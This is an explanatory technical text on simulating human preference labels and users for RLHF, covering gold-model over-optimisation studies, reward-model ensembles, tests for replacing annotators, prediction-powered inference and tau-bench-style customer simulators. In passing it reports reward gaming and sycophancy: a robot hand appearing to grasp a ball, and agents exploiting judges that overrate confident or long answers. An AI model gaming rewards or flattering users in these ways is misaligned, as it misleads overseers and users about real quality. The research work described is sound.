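The gold model is a neural network and makes mistakes of its own. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it chose an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it chose an answer that described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability". The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge, though few people would think it better.

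The proxies also resemble the gold model more than they would a person. All are versions of GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may make similar mistakes. If both models score confident language too highly, an agent that learns to sound confident will appear to improve on both scores.

The gold model is also perfectly consistent, unlike human annotators. If label noise makes over-optimisation worse, as AlpacaFarm suggests, the gold curves may peak later than curves from human labels would.

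The most important difference from human labelling is that the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Human labellers can approve of something they wouldn't want if they understood it better. A robot hand that Christiano and colleagues trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists sycophancy, or pandering to the user, among the problems that human feedback can cause. If the gold model has learned to score flattery highly, the experiment counts flattery as quality. Gao and colleagues consider this their main limitation, because their curves measure how well a proxy matches the gold model's labels, not how well those labels match what people want.

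### Remedies tested against a gold model

A gold model makes it cheap to test ways of preventing over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same labels with different random starting points. They compared three ways of combining the proxies' scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

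Suppose the five proxies score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, because one proxy overrates it. Taking the lowest score favours the second answer, 2.5 to 2. A disagreement penalty of half the variance also favours the second answer, because the first answer's variance of 4 reduces its score to 1, while the second answer's score stays at 2.5.

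The gold model came from AlpacaFarm and was trained on human labels. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the gold model's labels, citing how often people disagree. But two labellers who each make random mistakes on 25% of pairs disagree on 37.5% of them, which is near the top of the 25% to 40% range that Coste and colleagues give for people.

Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or penalising disagreement between them, eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, even when some labels were reversed. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 75% higher than a single proxy's. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the agent's performance.

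These results show that ensembles can prevent an agent from exploiting mistakes that only some of the proxies make. They are weaker evidence that ensembles help with mistakes in the labels. If labellers consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, all five proxies will learn the same preference, and there will be no disagreement to penalise. Neither random label reversals nor a gold model whose preferences count as the truth can test for this problem.

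In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement to reduce the number of labels needed for training. The labels came from a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The usual method collects every label before training the agent, whereas the new algorithm updates the agent after every 64 prompts and requests labels for the pairs of answers on which its reward estimates disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it performed as well as the usual method did with 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, Asghari and colleagues expect the algorithm with a million labels to match the usual method with a billion.

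The same simulator supplied the labels and scored the trained agents. Its choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which the algorithm also assumes, so the algorithm had a correct model of its labeller's noise. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the agent and makes complex choices, but this argument does not address disagreement between people. People may also disagree about the pairs that the algorithm rates as most informative, which would make a single answer less useful. The tenfold saving is well supported for this simulator, but only an experiment with human labellers could establish it for people.

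### Replacing human labels on purpose

AlpacaFarm's noisy pool of simulated annotators is meant to imitate crowdworkers, including their preference for long answers. Developers who train on AI feedback usually want good judgements instead, even where crowdworkers would judge differently.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is an early example in which a language model judges replies by written principles. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) reports that the method's reward model learned from AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Constitutional AI's developers added no random noise and had no reason to, because they weren't trying to predict the results of an experiment with people.

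Agreement with crowdworkers is a poor measure of AI feedback if the aim is to do better than they do. A better test is to train one agent on AI labels and another on human labels, then ask people which agent is better.

AI labels are so much cheaper than human labels that they are attractive even when they are somewhat worse. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, and that of a label from a frontier model at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Buying more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias, so a larger number of cheap AI labels can't make up for systematic errors in the model's judgments.

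### How AI and human labels compare

Early comparisons found little difference between training on AI feedback and training on human feedback. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), agents that Google trained on AI feedback beat agents trained on human feedback in 53% of comparisons on summaries and 50% on helpful dialogue.

Later results depend more on the task. *RLTHF* (2025) compared agents trained on GPT-4o's labels with agents trained on human labels. Their win rates were close on summaries (59.2% with AI labels, 60.2% with human labels), but human labels were clearly better on the conversations from the Bai project (49.2% with AI labels, 55.7% with human labels). A mixture of the two, with people relabelling only 6–7% of the pairs, beat both.

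Summaries may be easier for an AI labeller to judge because it can check them against the original text. Preferences that depend on a particular group or setting seem harder. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) asked five language models with up to 14 billion parameters to predict existing labels. On the Bai project's human labels, every model scored between 47% and 51%, no better than guessing. The largest model scored 90% on a dataset called Nectar and 71% on another called UltraFeedback, but GPT-4 had supplied the labels for both, so high agreement there may mean only that language models agree with one another.

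The models contained some information about human preferences that their answers did not reflect. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using 500 labelled pairs. It predicted the Bai labels with 57% to 62% accuracy, close to the 63% agreement between human labellers.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) found a similar gap in predicting where people prefer advertisements to appear in a chatbot's answers. Leading language models did not reliably predict these preferences. A model with eight billion parameters started out worse than all of them but did significantly better after training on human comparisons. The preferences were consistent enough for a small model to learn, so noise in the human labels can't explain the larger models' failure.

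Individual preferences are even harder to simulate. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested a language model that was given some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and had to predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, which the paper describes as too low for the model to replace people.

These studies test labels or judges. Few recent studies train the same agent on both human and AI labels and have people judge the results, as AlpacaFarm did. More often, studies train an agent on AI feedback alone and use human judges for a small final check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared an agent trained with rewards from prompted language models to its untrained version. A majority of AI judges preferred the trained agent in 63.3% of cases and the untrained one in 13.3%. For a majority of human judges, the figures were 50.7% and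 8.7%.

The human result looks weaker mainly because people declared more ties. When there was a winner, the trained agent won about 85% of the time with human judges and 83% with AI judges. This suggests that the AI feedback produced a real improvement, although the human judges were few and not experts. The experiment didn't include an agent trained on human labels, so it can't show whether those labels would have worked better.

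Most of this research also depends on a labeller that is more capable than the agent. Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4 to teach a much weaker model, and acknowledge that developers of state-of-the-art models have no stronger model to use. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which trained a model to write research plans, had the same limitation. The researchers tracked progress with a stronger language model and recruited 25 experts for a single comparison at the end. They note that anyone training a frontier model would need human experts at every stage.

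## Using a small human sample to check and correct simulated judgements

Suppose the online shop wants a language model to choose between its agent's draft replies. It can pay for a few hundred human labels, which are too few to train on but enough to check the model. The shop can use them to decide whether the model may replace its labellers on this task. Whatever it decides, it can also use them to correct an average computed from thousands of simulated labels.

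### Why an agreement rate does not settle the matter

The obvious check is to count how often the model and a person choose the same reply, but the count is hard to interpret because people disagree with one another. AlpacaFarm's simulated pool matched the crowdworkers' majority on 65% of pairs, close to the 66% that another crowdworker managed. If people agreed with one another 95% of the time, the same 65% would rule the model out. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that researchers have no accepted threshold for such scores. A score against the majority vote also doesn't show whether the model would do better than one more human annotator.

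An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one agent, so a judge that agrees with people less often can compare two agents more accurately. Suppose people prefer agent A's replies to agent B's exactly half the time. One judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, but its errors favour each agent equally often, so it correctly puts A's win rate at 50%. Another disagrees on only 10% of pairs, always because it prefers A's longer replies, so it puts A's win rate at 60%.

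### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose a test that compares the model with individual annotators. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as that person, and how many gave the same label as the model.
2. Record whether the person or the model was closer to the rest of the group, or whether they tied.
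3. Test statistically whether the model was closer often enough, after allowing for a margin ε that reflects the higher cost of human work.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

For the test in step 3, let d be 1 on an item where the person is closer, −1 where the model is closer and 0 for a tie. Write d̄ for the average of d over n items and s for its standard deviation. The test statistic is

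t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Suppose the shop leaves out one labeller and checks 100 pairs of drafts. The model is closer to the other labellers on 30 pairs, she is closer on 20, and they tie on 50. Then d̄ is −0.1, s is about 0.70, and s/√n is about 0.070. If ε, the allowance for cost, is 0.1, then t is about −2.8. A value that low would occur about 0.3% of the time if the model were only just outside the margin, so the model wins. If ε is 0, the same labels give a t of about −1.4, which would occur about 8% of the time, so the model does not win.

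Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. At 0.2, a model can win even if it is closer less often than the human labeller. If the model were closer on 20 pairs and the labeller on 25, t would be about −2.2, low enough for the model to win before any correction for multiple tests. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough for its price. In the researchers' experiments, almost every model failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and almost all passed when it was above 0.3.

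The correction in step 4 is needed because a model compared with many annotators will beat some of them by luck. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of declared wins that are false at or below 5%, even though the comparisons reuse the same labels. With three annotators, its strictest threshold is a probability of about 0.9%, and the shop's result of 0.3% meets it.

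The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset most like the preference labels in RLHF, in which experts compared two conversations between a user and a chatbot. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o matched the majority on MT-Bench 68% of the time and beat none of the three experts, even with ε at 0.2. On a task about how pairs of words are related, it matched the majority only 38% of the time but still passed with ε at 0.1, because the people agreed with one another only 33% of the time. The MT-Bench result is somewhat uncertain, because most items had only two expert labels and each expert had labelled only about 82 items on average. Newer models may also do better.

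Between 50 and 100 items were usually enough for a good model to pass at an ε of 0.2, and 100 to 150 at an ε of 0.1. Below 30 items, the t-test is unreliable.

A model can also pass the test without telling good outputs from bad ones. In SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, the experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model also gave mostly top scores and passed the test on this measure, though its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the experts' scores over the whole dataset. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving rare labels more weight in such cases. They also warn that a researcher could make a model look good by comparing it with careless annotators, so they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed.

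A judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score on the test. The test therefore suits a team that wants reliable labels, but not AlpacaFarm's noisy pool of simulated annotators, which has to be as inconsistent as real people.

### When annotators label different items

Few preference datasets have the same three people label every item. Crowdworkers join and leave during labelling, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes comparisons between panels instead of with individual annotators, so each item only needs three or more labels, which can come from anyone.

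The procedure draws items at random from the dataset, with repeats, and picks three human labels for each. These form the human panel. It then swaps one label per item for the model's label to form a mixed panel, and measures the agreement within each panel by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The researchers repeated this 300 times per test. A model passes if the following holds in at least 95% of the repetitions:

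R(mixed) + c · (1 − R(human)) > R(human)

R is the agreement within a panel, and c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept, which Omar and colleagues set at 0.1. If the human panel's agreement is 0.6, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement must stay above 0.56. If the human panel's agreement is 0.9, the margin is only 0.01. This margin depends on the task, whereas ε in the earlier test depends on the type of annotator.

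Omar and colleagues first tried the method on simulated annotators, where they knew the correct labels. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the more accurate models. They then tested 18 real models on 20 datasets. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. The larger number is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

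On the real datasets, too, about 100 items were often enough. For each model, the researchers averaged the smallest number of items with which it passed, counting only datasets on which it passed with 300 items. The median of these averages was 111. Because of that restriction, the averages indicate only how soon a suitable model is likely to pass. One image dataset had reliable correct labels, which allowed a direct check. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

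The test is least informative on preferences between generated outputs, the kind of data that RLHF uses most. Human agreement was below 0.2 in most of the researchers' datasets of this kind. The margin grows as people disagree more, and in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. A team whose labellers agree less than that should clarify its instructions before it considers replacing any of them.

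A model can also pass for annotators as a whole but fail for a subgroup. DICES-350 is a dataset of safety judgements about chatbot conversations that records the annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on its pooled labels, but only Gemma-3-12B passed when Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version of the test, closer to what AlpacaFarm needed, for researchers who want to preserve the differences between people. It rejects a model whose labels are more consistent than people's.

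Neither test detects mistakes that people and the model share. Crowdworkers in the Bai project favoured dead web links, for example, and a simulated annotator that favoured them equally would agree with the crowdworkers and pass.

### Correcting an average

Even a model that passes will make some errors, and these may favour one agent. If the shop wants to know how often customers would prefer its new agent, it can measure the model's average error on a small human sample and subtract it from the model's estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) generalised this idea in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, building on an estimator that survey statisticians already used.

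Let f(x) be the simulated label for an item x and y the human label, with 1 meaning that the new agent's reply is better and 0 that the old agent's is. The shop has N items with only simulated labels and n items with both kinds. The estimate is

estimate = average of f over the N items − average of (f − y) over the n items

Suppose a language model judges 10,000 pairs of replies and prefers the new agent in 62% of them. The shop draws another 200 pairs at random and has both the model and a person label them. On these, the model prefers the new agent 60% of the time and the person 53% of the time. The model is too favourable by seven points, so the corrected win rate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

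The corrected estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the simulator is. The simulated preference for the new agent is the same on average in both samples, so it cancels and leaves the human average. A poor simulator only makes the estimate less precise.

The precision depends on how much the errors vary. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √( Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N )

If the model and the person disagreed on 40 of the 200 pairs, the interval is about 55% ± 6.2 points. The human labels alone would give 53% ± 6.9 points. Adding the 10,000 simulated labels narrows the interval by only a tenth, and the shop still can't be confident that customers prefer the new agent. If the shop had ignored the bias and reported the 62%, its interval would have been about ± 1 point around a figure that is probably too high.

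### How many human labels the simulated ones are worth

With a bad enough simulator, the correction adds more noise than the simulated labels remove. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a setting λ that controls how much the simulated labels count:

estimate = average of y over the n items + λ · (average of f over the N items − average of f over the n items)

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the same as in the original method. The bracketed term averages to zero, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The method chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that the best value is closely related to the correlation between human and simulated labels.

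The gain is easy to calculate in the simple case where both people and the simulator prefer each agent half the time and simulated labels are unlimited. Let a be the rate at which the simulated label matches the human one.

A human label then has a variance of 0.25. The difference f − y is 0 when the labels match and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is 1 − a. At λ = 1, each human label is therefore equivalent to 0.25/(1 − a) human labels used alone. The correlation between human and simulated labels is 2a − 1, which is also the best λ here. At that λ, the remaining variance is 0.25 × (1 − (2a − 1)²), so each human label is equivalent to 1/(1 − (2a − 1)²) human labels used alone.

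| Agreement with the human label | Best λ | Worth of 200 human labels, untuned (λ = 1) | Worth of 200 human labels, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 500 | 556 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

At 65% agreement, the untuned method is worse than discarding the simulated labels, because it makes an estimate from 200 human labels only as precise as one from 143 human labels alone. The tuned method matches the precision of about 220 human labels, a gain of about 20 even with an unlimited supply of simulated labels. At 90% agreement, it matches the precision of 556. Tuning matters most for weak simulators, and the untuned method improves on using human labels alone only above 75% agreement.

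Disagreement among people limits the gain from any simulator, because no simulator can reliably predict which response an individual will prefer when people disagree about a pair. If two people agree at a rate A and the labels are balanced, even the best possible predictor makes each human label worth at most 1/(2 − 2A) labels used alone. At the InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate of 73%, 200 labels would be worth at most about 370.

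The same arithmetic gives the number of human labels a study needs. To estimate a win rate near 50% to within five points either way, a researcher needs about 385 human labels without a simulator, 350 with one that agrees 65% of the time and 139 with one that agrees 90% of the time. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%, the researcher needs about 785, 714 and 283 respectively. The figures with a simulator assume unlimited simulated labels. With only 2,000 simulated labels and 90% agreement, 200 human labels give the same precision as 478 human labels alone, rather than 556. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning such studies.

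Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models that grade other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's average by estimating how often it passes good answers and how often it fails bad ones, a method that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares that correction with prediction-powered inference and finds that prediction-powered inference is less biased in small samples and gives more efficient intervals. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the tuned estimate to evaluate automatic metrics by the number of human labels they save, which is easier to act on than their correlation with human scores.

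This correction applies to an average and leaves the individual labels unchanged. An agent trained on the model's labels will still learn to write the longer replies that the model overrates, even if the shop reports the final win rate correctly. The original method also covers logistic regression, so it could correct a Bradley–Terry reward that is a weighted sum of measured features, such as length and politeness. Its guarantee does not extend to neural network reward models.

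### When the correction stops being valid

The human sample must be drawn at random from the items the shop wants to average. If people label only the pairs on which the model seems unsure, they will find a higher error rate than in the full set, and the correction will be wrong. The pairs selected for relabelling in *RLTHF*, for example, were useful for training but would not give a valid average without further adjustment. Pairs from last summer's customers may also not represent this winter's customers.

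The simulator must also be independent of the human sample. If the shop rewrites the model's prompt until its choices match the 200 human labels, the measured error will be smaller than the error on the other 10,000 pairs. The shop should use separate labels to improve the prompt.

Both conditions can hold for one agent and fail for the next, because a judge's errors depend on what it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when researchers measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result for several models. This is tempting with the Rogan–Gladen correction:

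true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. If it passes 60% of an agent's answers, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%, as the share that are good. Suppose a new agent writes bad answers in a more confident tone, and the judge passes 40% of them instead of 30%. Half of this agent's answers are still good, but the judge passes 65% of them overall, and the formula with the old error rates gives 58%.

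The denominator, known as Youden's J, magnifies the error in the pass rate. Here J is 0.6, so a five-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of about eight points in the result. With a weak judge whose J is 0.2, it would become 25 points.

Fiedler found errors of this kind with real models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected scores of two language-model judges put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and the intervals excluded zero. When Fiedler used PPI++ with a separate labelled sample for each model, Gemma came out 15 and 14 points ahead, which was the right direction but about three times the true gap. Both judges were very poor at grading Gemma's answers,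 with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, and much better at grading Qwen's.

Comparing J across the two models would have revealed the problem with a shared correction in biology, but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the judges' J did not differ reliably between the models and the models' true accuracy was almost identical, yet the shared correction still put Gemma six to nine points behind. Using a separate sample for each model is safer, but it doubles the cost of labelling for two models.

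Fiedler compared two different models, whereas in RLHF the agent itself changes. The result can be expected to be worse if the judge also supplies the reward, because over-optimisation tends to make the judge's error grow in the agent's favour as training continues.

Suppose the shop trains its agent further against the same model, and the model now picks the agent in 80% of pairs. Subtracting the old correction of seven points would give an estimate of 73%. If people prefer the agent in only 58% of pairs, the model's error has grown to 22 points, and the shop can find this out only by taking a new human sample. The replacement tests also need a new human sample, because a pass on the old agent's replies may not hold for different replies.

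Changing the judge is cheaper because, as long as the agent's outputs stay the same, the shop can measure the new judge's errors on pairs that people have already labelled, without buying more labels.

### Dividing a human budget

The replacement tests and the correction need different kinds of sample. To measure how far people agree, the shop needs at least three labels on each item, so 100 items need 300 labels. To estimate a win rate, it is better to spread the same 300 labels over 300 items. If the shop's labellers agree 73% of the time, three labels on each of 100 items estimate the win rate only as precisely as about 156 labels on separate items would. It therefore makes sense to pay for repeated labels once, to decide whether the model is usable, and then collect one label per item.

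The size of the later samples depends on how well the model matches people, which the shop has already measured using the repeated labels. If the match is near 65%, simulated labels will hardly reduce the number of human labels needed, and the shop should plan as if it had no simulator.

When the shop compares two agents, it should divide the human labels in proportion to the standard deviation of the judge's errors on each agent. If that standard deviation is twice as large for agent A as for agent B, 200 of 300 labels should go to A and 100 to B. The variance of the comparison is then 10% lower than with an even split. The Rogan–Gladen correction also requires labels for both good and bad answers, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an algorithm for dividing labels between them that can shorten the confidence interval.

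The shop has to save part of its labelling budget until training is over. Suppose it can afford 800 human labels. It could use 300 to test the model on the starting agent's replies and keep 250 for each of the two trained agents that look best. If the model still agrees with people on 90% of the trained agents' replies, the shop will know each agent's win rate to within about 3.7 points. If agreement has dropped to 65% during training, the margin will be about 5.9 points, barely better than the 6.2 points from the human labels alone.

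## Building a simulator that converses with the agent

The online shop needs a user simulator if its agent is to practise on simulated customers. The shop can build one without human data, by writing rules or instructing a language model, or it can draw on records of real conversations. Human data tends to make the simulated customer more lifelike, but it can give the shop less control over what the customer asks for.

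| Simulator | Data it needs | What the developer controls | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script or rules | None | Every message | Cannot answer a question that nobody planned for |
| Role-played user with a goal | A written goal | The task and its facts | Too clear, polite and cooperative |
| Role-played user with a persona or a real opening message | A short description, or one real message | Also the mood or the opening | Overacts, or sounds like an assistant after the opening |
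| Role-played user with an extracted profile | At least one real conversation per user | Also the writing style | Style gets in the way of the task |
| Fine-tuned user model | Many thousands of real conversations | The general goal | Adds or leaves out requests |

### From scripts to language models

A fixed script sends the same messages in the same order. A scripted customer might first say that her kettle is broken, then that she needs a new one by Saturday. If the agent answers the first message by asking for a photo of the lid, the script still sends the second, which doesn't answer the question. A script is still useful for testing first replies, because every version of the agent gets the same opening message.

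In the 2000s, researchers built rule-based simulators that could respond to the agent and used them to train dialogue systems by reinforcement learning. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program as having a goal and an agenda, which is a list of the user's pending actions. The kettle customer's agenda might be to report the fault, state the deadline and confirm her address. If the agent asks for an order number, a rule adds the answer to the top of the list. The developer controls everything the customer does but has to write a rule for every kind of question. Researchers later used neural networks to generate the user's actions, and most now use role-played users.

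### The design of τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, used a role-played user to test customer-service agents. The retail half of their benchmark has 115 tasks and an invented database of 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The other half has 50 tasks at an airline. Each task has four components:

- An instruction tells the simulated customer who she is, what she wants and which options she prefers. The agent never sees it.
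- Tools let the agent look up records and change them, for example by exchanging an item.
- A policy tells the agent what it may do. In the shop, it must verify the customer's identity, get a clear yes before changing anything, and make only one exchange per order.
- An answer key lists the database changes that a correct agent would make.

The customer, originally played by GPT-4, sees the agent's messages but not its use of the tools. When the customer model writes a stop marker, a program computes the reward:

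r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. In one task, the customer wants to know how much each of two options would save her, so the messages must include 54.04 and 41.64.

This check is fast and needs no judge, but it requires an instruction with exactly one correct outcome. If the instruction doesn't name a payment method, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore tried each draft with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewrote whatever was ambiguous. They also wrote fallback choices into some instructions, such as one for a customer who wants a clicky, full-size keyboard with a coloured backlight or, failing that, no backlight. Real customers often haven't decided such things in advance,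 and the agent gets little practice at helping them decide.

The check can also pass an agent that broke the policy, for example by making the right exchange without asking for confirmation.

Because the customer model words its messages differently each time, repeated runs show how reliable an agent is. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is

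pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over tasks, where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, and a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21%. GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

Later versions of τ-bench add 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025), and the agent has to guide the customer through using them. *J-tau* (2026) reports that, even after revisions, some τ-bench tasks have no solution or more than one acceptable outcome.

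### How one instruction becomes a conversation

One retail instruction describes Mei Kovacs, a customer who wants a bigger water bottle and a dimmer desk lamp. For the lamp, she prefers an AC adapter to a battery, and a battery to USB. If the agent asks for confirmation, she should exchange only the lamp.

A simulated user will make up whatever its instruction leaves out, and what it makes up varies from run to run. In one transcript that Yao and colleagues published, the simulated customer asks to exchange two items, and the agent, a GPT-4o model, asks for her email address. Her instruction doesn't include one, so the simulator invents an address from her username. The database has no match, and the agent then finds her by name and postcode. The instructions in two other published transcripts also leave out the email address. One customer says she has forgotten it, and the other declines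 to share it.

Next, the agent offers two lamps as matches for her request, one dim and one with medium brightness, the same as the lamp she already owns. The customer picks the medium one. The agent lists the details of the old and new lamps, with "medium" beside each, and asks her to confirm. She says yes, the agent makes the exchange, and the final database doesn't match the answer key.

The agent made a mistake by offering the medium lamp, and Yao and colleagues list this run among the agent's failures. But the agent had also offered the correct lamp, and a customer who followed her instruction would have chosen it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated customer approved the medium lamp without checking it, and argue that real customers make such mistakes too. They do, but the benchmark does not control how often its simulated customers make them, so a more careless customer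 model would lower the agent's score.

The same customer also gives her full ranking of power sources in one message, as soon as the agent invites her to describe what she wants. A real customer might say only that her lamp is too bright, and think about the plug when she sees the options. To avoid such full answers, *UserBench* has its simulated users start with vague goals and reveal their preferences a little at a time. Models don't always follow instructions to withhold information, though. When *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench with six models as the customer, Claude 3 Sonnet tended to volunteer information that it should have withheld.

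### Why assistants make poor users

Developers train chat models to be helpful, clear and complete, and a model instructed to play a customer keeps those habits. Real users write little, because typing is work, and stop once they have what they need. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses a grading prompt that penalises the usual faults of simulated users, including asking "How can I help?", writing polished messages when playing someone who writes tersely, and merging several follow-up questions into one.

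Naous and colleagues tested whether models stay in the user's role. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering only 39% of the time, although a real user who knew the answer would not have asked. In a second test, the user asked a factual question, such as who sang a certain song, and the assistant suggested a different topic. GPT-4o kept to its question 71% of the time. A user with a goal has to be somewhat stubborn about changes of direction that an assistant should accept.

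A more capable assistant can be worse at simulating a user. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in role 80% of the time, about twice as often as GPT-4o. Even when the researchers told the models to be brief, spread information over several messages and make occasional typos, a program that detects AI-written text rated GPT-4o's messages only 3% likely to be human, compared with 90% for real users' messages.

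### Personas and real opening messages

A developer can try to make a role-played user less agreeable by describing a personality. Many τ-bench instructions do this, and one ends, "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

Zhu and colleagues found that models often exaggerate such descriptions. When told that it was extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote simply that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the emotional instructions and 514 without them. Researchers who run the same benchmark with different customer models are therefore testing their agents differently.

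Removing these instructions made the retail tasks easier with all six customer models. The agent's average success rate on those tasks rose from 61% to 68%, while its success rate on the airline tasks hardly changed. The largest improvement, 17 points, came with GPT-4o, which barely overacted, so overacting can't be the whole explanation. Some of the instructions probably made the tasks harder even when the customer model followed them sensibly.

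Another option is to copy a real customer's first message from the shop's records and let the model write the user's later messages. This needs little data and gives the agent a request with realistic wording and omissions, but it controls only the opening. The role test above also used a supplied first message, and GPT-4o usually slipped out of the role in the user's second message.

### Profiles from real conversations

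To control style throughout the conversation, Zhu and colleagues extracted 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They filtered 3.2 million conversations down to 21,637 in English with at least three substantial turns. GPT-4o read each person's conversations and wrote a profile of up to 15 commands for the simulator, each with examples from that person's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with the example "hmm i think the older people". The examples show how strongly to apply a command, which reduces overacting.

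The researchers tested the profiles on 600 real conversations. GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted, played the user in a new conversation with the same goal, and judged whether the real and simulated users matched on five features. Four concerned manner: personality, writing style, pacing and how the user shared information. The simulator matched the real user on these 6% to 8% of the time without a profile and 26% to 39% of the time with one. The fifth feature, technical knowledge, matched 93% of the time either way, which raises the overall averages to 24% without a profile and 45% with one.

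The improvement is probably smaller for new conversations. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations from the conversation being imitated but kept the commands, which GPT-4o had written partly or wholly from that same conversation in 530 of the 600 cases. The low scores without a profile also come from an old model. On the same test, *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an overall score of 80.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 94.0 for a much smaller model trained to simulate users.

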